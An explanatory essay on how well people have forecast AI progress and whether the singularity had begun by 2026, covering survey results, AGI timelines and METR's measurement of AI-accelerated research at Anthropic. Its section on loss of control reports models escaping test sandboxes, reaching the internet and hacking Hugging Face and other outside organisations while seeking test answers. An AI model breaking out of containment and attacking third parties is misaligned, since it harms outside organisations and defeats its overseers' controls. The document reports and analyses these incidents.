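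Many of the failed predictions were too early. In 2018 the writers expected access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies to become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but the US didn't impose its main export controls on chips until 2022. In 2021 they expected Anthropic to become a third leader in AGI research by 2022. They also made the opposite mistake in 2024, when they predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

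The writers' success rate is hard to compare with anyone else's because they gave no probabilities and their predictions vary widely in difficulty, from Nvidia keeping its dominant position to a drug discovered with machine learning succeeding in trials. They also grade themselves, sometimes generously. They predicted that a smaller image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88%, and counted the prediction as correct when one reached 89.53%.

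### What 421 people expected for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest is more informative, because everyone answered the same questions. In the survey, 421 people forecast at the end of 2024 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores below include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
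| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
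| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These people were not typical of the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Even so, the group overestimated only SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. It was about right on two other measures and too low on three.

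On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins cybersecurity contests might also help attackers and draw more scrutiny to the company. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to the benchmark's faulty tests.

The revenue forecast was the worst of the underestimates. The survey's starting figure was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but the actual total grew 4.8 times. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

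Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise three of its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the group's Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the score for forecasting 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks the respondents mainly underestimated how much chatbots could help people with little training make weapons.

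Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 and Wildeford came 14th, but Cotra forecast revenue of only $17 billion. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. People are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness. Revenue may have beaten expectations again in 2026. Her median forecast for the three companies' annualised revenue in December was $110 billion, and Anthropic alone had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July.

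People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse in the survey than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. However, someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because high scores may not lead to useful AI workers. Epoch AI describes this question as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much later dates. A one-year test of benchmark forecasts can't settle their disagreement.

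### The dates that groups give for AGI

Three groups have predicted the arrival of human-level AI repeatedly or in large numbers. The first is researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, whom the research group AI Impacts surveyed in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The second is a three-year panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters". Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on world politics. The third group is the forecasters on Metaculus.

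| Group | What has to happen | Earlier median | Latest median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (asked in 2016) | 2042 (asked in December 2024) |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2136 (2016) | 2098 (December 2024) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | — | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |
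| The institute's superforecasters | The same | — | 2047, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| Metaculus forecasters | One system passes four set tests | 2062 (2020) | October 2032 (July 2026) |

**AI Impacts.** *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the largest of these surveys, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023. About half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The rest gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. When asked about machines doing every task, respondents' answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years (by about 2040) in the first format and within 34 years (by about 2057) in the second, although the question was the same.

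The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, yet Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that respondents first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

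A single median year also doesn't show how uncertain the respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the researchers' answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests summarizing them as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The researchers' predicted date for machines doing every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. But for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers in the newer surveys predicted later dates. Judging by the later answers, the researchers surveyed in 2016 may have expected particular skills too early and AI that can do every task too late.

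AI Impacts collected the answers to the newest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received answers from about 10% and analysed 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

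The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives its panel's dates for AGI on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%. Someone who agreed with that figure, and whose median date was 2050 if AGI did arrive before 2100, would give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach even odds some years later.

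The panel's experts also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in answers to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. They found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. The public expected even less than the experts did. Portfolio reports that the public's median forecast was for AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the panel's experts expected 18%.

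A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticises how the institute asked about AI in 2030. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. That share isn't the scenario's probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, so reporting the answer as a 20% chance of rapid progress would misrepresent their view.

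Metaculus forecasters have changed their forecast the most. Their median date for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), and July 2032 by August 2025. It has hardly changed since then.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. The choice of forecasters can greatly affect the forecast. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition of AGI gave a median chance of only 25% that it would arrive by 2048, though they answered before ChatGPT appeared.

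Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But the forecasters saw the same products and read much of the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked in isolation. Only events, not revised forecasts, can show whether the old dates were wrong, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that too few AGI forecasts have reached their deadlines to check anyone's calibration.

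### Where the groups' forecasts have come due

The groups' shorter-term forecasts provide some evidence, and they have usually been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all subjects, including climate and nuclear war, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

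The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and AI specialists in a forecasting tournament both greatly underestimated how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters' estimates were further off. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI specialists gave 9%, but only five of them answered.

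The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel seems to have repeated the mistake. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Mathematics may prove to be the most striking case. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast is still open. If the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI claimed in September 2026 holds up and counts as a solution, it would meet the condition more than 13 years early. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would have meant only about 7% by the end of 2026. In 2023, AI Impacts' researchers also expected solving such a problem to take AI more than ten years, which they expected of few other tasks.

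Groups can also predict events too early, as traders in the prediction market did when they expected GPT-5 in 2024. The AI Digest respondents expected about three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. The first forecast depended on a product's name and the second on public opinion, so neither was about what AI could do.

### Is there a fair comparison?

No fair comparison exists between the best-known commentators and forecasting groups. It would require both to answer the same questions at the same time, with probabilities, and someone to record every answer. Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman choose their own questions and rarely give probabilities. Most of the predictions in Taylor's collection come from social media posts and interviews, and she includes only those she noticed.

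The AI Digest survey comes closest, because it includes a few people who also comment on AI in public. Two of them, Cotra and Wildeford, did very well, but their results don't show how commentators do on average. Luck also matters when 421 people answer about ten questions, so some of those near the top would probably rank much lower if the survey were repeated.

Even in a fair comparison, a group has a mathematical advantage over its typical member. Let fᵢ be each person's forecast, m the average forecast and x the outcome. Then

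(m − x)² = average of (fᵢ − x)² − average of (fᵢ − m)².

The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members' forecasts minus a term that measures how much the members disagree. That term can't be negative, so the group's average forecast never has a larger squared error than its members have on average.

Suppose two people had forecast 20% and 60% on FrontierMath, where the outcome was 40.7%. Each would have missed by about 20 points, but their average of 40% would have missed by only 0.7 points because one forecast was too low and the other too high. If the same two people had forecast revenue of $10 billion and $20 billion, when the outcome was $30.4 billion, both would have been too low. Their average of $15 billion would have missed by $15.4 billion, while the higher forecast would have missed by $10.4 billion.

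Averaging therefore helps most when people make different mistakes. It can't correct an error that everyone shares, such as assuming that revenue will double or triple. An unusually good individual can still beat the group, though picking that person beforehand is hard.

### Do people choose dates within their own lifetimes?

One popular explanation for early dates is that people want to live to see the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to Rodney Brooks, who worked with her, each had predicted a date around their own 70th birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, but his evidence was anecdotal.

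Some older predictions fit the pattern of placing the event late in the predictor's own life. Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any human work within twenty years pointed to 1985, when he would be 69. Ray Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, his predicted year. Today's company heads fit the pattern much less well. Musk is 55 in the year he predicted superintelligence would arrive, and Demis Hassabis will be 54 in 2030, the end of his predicted range. Both dates fall within the speaker's expected lifetime, but so would almost any date in the next 25 years.

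A stricter version of the law is that people expect AI to arrive near the very end of their lives. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a database of 257 predictions about AI. Many of the dates fell well before or well after the predictor's likely death. This is good evidence against the stricter version, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking by particular people.

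A reader of Taylor's collection suspected the opposite: that older people, especially researchers, expect AI to improve later than younger people do. Nobody in that discussion tested this.

### Is AGI always 15 to 25 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Over a third of the predictions in their set put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but the predictor may have retired before anyone can check it.

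Armstrong and Sotala's figure of "over a third" is far from "always". Their data include only published predictions that someone later found, so they have the same selection effect as Taylor's. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn ranges and vague statements into single dates. They reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

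Recent forecasts only partly follow the rule. Between 2016 and 2024, the date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 19 years earlier, and the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If researchers had always said 20 years, the date would have moved eight years later. On Metaculus, the wait fell from 42 years to about six. Company heads mostly name dates less than five years away. The researchers' latest estimate of 18 years is in the traditional range, as are the Forecasting Research Institute panel's dates of 2047 and 2050, but the researchers had given much longer estimates for years.

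### Money and attention

Commercial interest plausibly explains some of the grandest claims about AI, but the record doesn't show that it is the main cause of error. Company heads benefit when people believe that AGI is near, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suggestion that some of these claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". But people with no AI company to promote, such as @chatgpt21, made some of the worst overestimates, while OpenAI, despite its large commercial interest, was too cautious about when AI would make significant discoveries. Outside forecasters also underestimated revenue by almost half. If company heads had exaggerated everything that could impress investors, forecasters who gave their claims even some weight should have overestimated it.

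Attention to the highest forecasts may explain more, because it can make people seem to overestimate AI even if they are right on average. Suppose 1,000 people forecast a benchmark score that turns out to be 40%. Their forecasts average 40%, and two-thirds of them fall within 15 points of it. If the errors follow a bell curve and the press reports only the 50 highest forecasts, those will average about 71%. Readers will conclude that people overestimate AI, although the group as a whole was unbiased.

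The same thing can happen with sceptics. A newspaper that wants a dissenting voice will prefer someone who calls AI a bubble about to burst over someone who expects growth to slow a little. Collections such as Taylor's probably contain more overestimates partly because confident predictions of amazing things are more common and spread further. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for AI.

The best evidence on how fame relates to forecasting comes from politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living. Over about two decades, he asked them for probabilities, usually that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. They did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. The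 experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than the others.

Tetlock's result fits Musk, whose wording grew more certain as his deadlines passed, better than Shane Legg, who has kept to 2028 since 2011. Journalists may prefer guests who sound certain, so the result doesn't show that fame makes people forecast badly. Tetlock's later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, who beat other forecasters partly by starting from how often similar events had happened before. That habit works well for questions about wars and elections, where dramatic change within a year is rare. It may also explain why superforecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores more than the specialists did, since those scores were rising much faster than almost anything in their earlier questions.

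## Had the singularity begun by 2026, as Altman and Musk said?

The singularity had begun by 2026 only in a weak sense. By the autumn of that year, AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, perhaps enough to double the pace of progress there. But people still ran the research, and nobody has shown that the speed-up can sustain itself, as it would in the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. AI has not become impossible to forecast, and as far as the public knows, people can still switch the systems off.

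### The declarations

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | Elon Musk, on X | "We have entered the Singularity" |
| 31 January | Musk, on X | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" |
| May | Demis Hassabis | Humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity" |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, on the podcast Relentless | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| Late July | Musk, on X | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." |

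The January post, quoted on the personal blog Pa Rock's Ramble (2026), did not define the singularity. In a podcast with Peter Diamandis released the same week, Musk called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to LaPresse (2026). An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can come back. As evidence, Musk cited exponential growth from better algorithms, chips and data.

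By the end of January 2026, Musk was more cautious. After AI agents began posting to one another on a social network called Moltbook, he commented that this was only the beginning of the singularity, since people use less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune, 2026). But the amount of energy a civilisation uses is weak evidence of how intelligent its machines are.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Hassabis's remark about foothills. The remark is the mildest of the five because it implies that the singularity is still ahead, and it fits his forecast of AGI by 2029 or 2030.

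Altman told the podcast that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) connects this to his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon and that the change would be gradual. He wasn't claiming that OpenAI had built AGI or a system that could improve itself indefinitely.

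Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Musk's late-July post. According to Live Science, Musk pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. But being superhuman at many things is a low bar, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

### Definitions and motives

Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job, and that Altman was copying Musk. He also complains that none of the executives had defined "singularity". That is slightly unfair to Musk, who did describe a point of no return, though he didn't say how to tell whether people have passed it.

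Marcus uses "singularity" in Good's sense, a step beyond AGI at which machines can do anything an expert can do and much more. He told Live Science it was "laughable" to think AI had already passed this point. By that standard he is right, since AI still fails at much ordinary professional work. He also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again.

The timing of the claims gives some support to those who suspect salesmanship. Musk's company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round as he spoke to Diamandis. Electrek (2026) links his claims to falling sales at Tesla, his car company, and notes that he also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity" after AGI had failed to arrive by the dates he predicted earlier. Altman's podcast appeared days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack.

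This explanation fits Jensen Huang less well. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips on which most AI depends, so he has as much to gain from excitement as anyone. Yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. He may have a different commercial reason for doing so, because people who believe that a singularity has begun are more likely to want a slowdown in AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists him among those who opposed a slowdown.

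### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The self-improvement loop is the sense of "singularity" with the most evidence. Even Jon Crowcroft, who calls the declarations nonsense, told Live Science that AI improving mainly through its own coding and optimising is "certainly a thing slowly arriving". He adds that people have always used tools to make better tools, from flint axes to compilers, which translate code into a form computers can run.

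In June, Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and wrote "We are not there yet". By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that work took none of people's time, they could spend it all on the other 74%, and everything would get done about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because people supervise the work Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest.

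METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 staff. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's own capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that this was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

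Staff said that AI worked mostly as an assistant. It could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

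The 1.9 figure has its own weaknesses. METR warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result also relies on models Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi observes that someone looking only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

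### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of the two ways to meet it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says its newest model doesn't seem close to that.

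The second way is a doubling of progress, meaning that one year brings as much as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. Several conditions apply:

- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
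- Continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

Comparing against the fastest earlier period prevents a slow baseline from producing a doubling by itself. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't be enough to double the pace of model improvement, since their productivity is only one of the things that determine it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate, but METR thought it made the acceleration sound smaller than it was. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The uncertainty range METR later published is too wide to distinguish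 1.97 from 2.

Anthropic's position then changed within days. On 2 November, in documents for its stock market listing, it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying the model had not met the threshold but that this judgement was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

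These last two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, so the determination is partly a forecast. It is more credible than a post on X, since companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* adds that there is no evidence yet of a system that can improve itself autonomously.

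### What separates a loop that fades from one that grows

A doubling of speed doesn't by itself show that a runaway has started. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

As a simplified example, suppose people working without AI would improve their models by 10 points a year on some index. Better models speed up research, so each point of improvement leads to another half point. The first 10 points bring 5 more, those 5 bring 2.5, and the total approaches 20. AI has doubled the pace of progress, but the pace stays at 20 points a year because the extra gains shrink with each round.

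Now suppose each point leads to another 1.2 points. The first 10 lead to 12, which lead to 14.4, and each round is larger than the last. The total keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

If k is the extra progress that each point brings, the total is

10 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …),

which equals 10/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. In this example, the condition for a self-sustaining loop is that each improvement leads to at least one more of the same size.

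The doubling that METR measured fits a k of 0.5, half the threshold. It also fits the start of a growing loop, because with a k of 1.2 the total passes 20 after one round. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to see whether the speed-up keeps rising when staff and computing power grow only at their usual rates.

The value of k can also change. It rises as AI learns to do more kinds of research and falls if the easy improvements run out or experiments have to wait for chips. Near the threshold, small changes in k have a large effect. A k of 0.8 makes progress 5 times as fast, and 0.9 makes it 10 times as fast. This helps explain why well-informed people can disagree so much about next year even when they agree about the present.

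METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress in the next 12 months, which suggests that k isn't about to fall. METR wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

Recent estimates of the speed-up have risen, but they are successive estimates of roughly the same change, so they don't show that the speed-up itself grew by that much in a few weeks. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report. The document for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, and METR put it at 1.9. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

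Evidence from other companies is thinner. OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of two to four hours in October, and Ramez Naam put their 80% time horizon at 16 minutes. Agents this unreliable can save researchers a lot of typing but leave most of a research project to people. If Naam is right, k is probably still well below 1 at OpenAI.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that progress could accelerate further by default. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". He defended the redactions, saying that a full explanation of the speed-up would help others go faster too.

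### The view from an exponential curve

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks the feeling of living at a turning point is no evidence that we are at one. He told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat.

A quantity that doubles every year gains as much in the coming year as it did in all the years before. That is as true in 1996 as in 2026, so someone on such a curve could believe they had reached a turning point in any year. Altman's and Musk's impressions of how fast things are moving are therefore weak evidence that the singularity had begun.

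Seth's argument doesn't explain METR's measurement, because an exponential curve has a constant rate of growth and METR found that the rate had changed. On an index like Anthropic's, steady progress looks like a straight line, and after October 2025 the line became about twice as steep. A slow baseline or a few good ideas that won't recur might explain the change, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the first months of the acceleration.

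### Has AI become harder to predict?

Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. If one had begun, forecasts for the next year or so should have become less accurate.

AI progress in 2026 surprised some people who follow it closely. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI research to speed up by only 15% to 30% during the year. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for METR's time horizons looked far too low by March.

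People remember these cases because they are striking. Cotra's forecasts for ten tasks, made the same month, have held up much better. By August, AI had completed no more of the tasks than her probabilities implied for the whole year. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent's forecasts for two difficult benchmarks a year ahead were almost exactly right, whereas the tournament forecasters of 2022 had badly underestimated progress on their benchmarks. The questions and the people were different, so this doesn't prove that forecasting improved, but it is hard to interpret as a collapse in accuracy. Most forecasts for 2026 can't be scored until the year is over.

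Uncertainty about the pace makes the future harder to predict, but a forecast is still possible. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the rate stays constant, the next two years would bring between 2.6 and six years' worth of progress at the old speed, which is a wide range to plan for.

Altman expects the singularity to be "hugely positive" for the world. That is also hard to reconcile with this sense of the word, which implies that nobody can predict what comes after a singularity.

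### Have people lost control?

The summer's security incidents are the main evidence for a loss of control. During a hacking test, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure while looking for the test's answers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also broken out during a security evaluation and hacked several outside organisations.

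Musk cited incidents like these as signs of the singularity. Nobody had asked the models to attack a real company, and the attack surprised the people running the test. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the event triggering the singularity would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

Crowcroft attributes the attack to ordinary incompetence. He says OpenAI hadn't properly sealed its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software that might do harm. He and his colleagues built a system for Britain's National Health Service that keeps confidential data behind two firewalls, and the country's financial regulator has safely run trading programs in a sandbox for years. Marcus thinks OpenAI's usual safeguards would have prevented the attack, and the company says it had reduced them for the test.

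In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), which responds directly to Altman's podcast, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also blame poor security. They argue that people can easily mistake a security failure for an awakening because chatbots talk like people. They also reject the idea that machines are catching up with people on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

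The sceptics explain well how the models got out, but less well why they tried. A model that will attack strangers to get a better test score is a problem even if a stronger sandbox would have held it, and more capable models will need stronger sandboxes. But failing to contain a system once is much less serious than being unable to stop it, and Marcus says people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off".

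He adds that they don't do so mainly because of greed, which points to a different way of losing control, in which a company can shut down all its models but feels unable to slow down while its rivals continue. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. METR's investigation of his company, Anthropic, ended on 29 October and found that progress there was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's safety policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it can't commit to following them alone.

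Anthropic also warns investors that as Claude takes on more of the company's research, parts of the work may become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. It plans to respond by recording all critical development activity and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, so people would depend on one AI system to notice when another was misbehaving.

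### Would anyone notice the beginning?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, thinks it may be impossible to say exactly when the singularity begins. According to The Week, he too compares it to a black hole, whose event horizon a person would cross without noticing. If the comparison is apt, Musk and Altman can't know from the inside that the singularity has begun.

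Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Current systems don't keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant new recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This objection is more concrete than most because researchers could observe when systems begin to keep learning as they work.

Seth likewise thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Anthropic's experience with a much smaller change gives this view some support. The company warned investors in October that it might recognise a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before.
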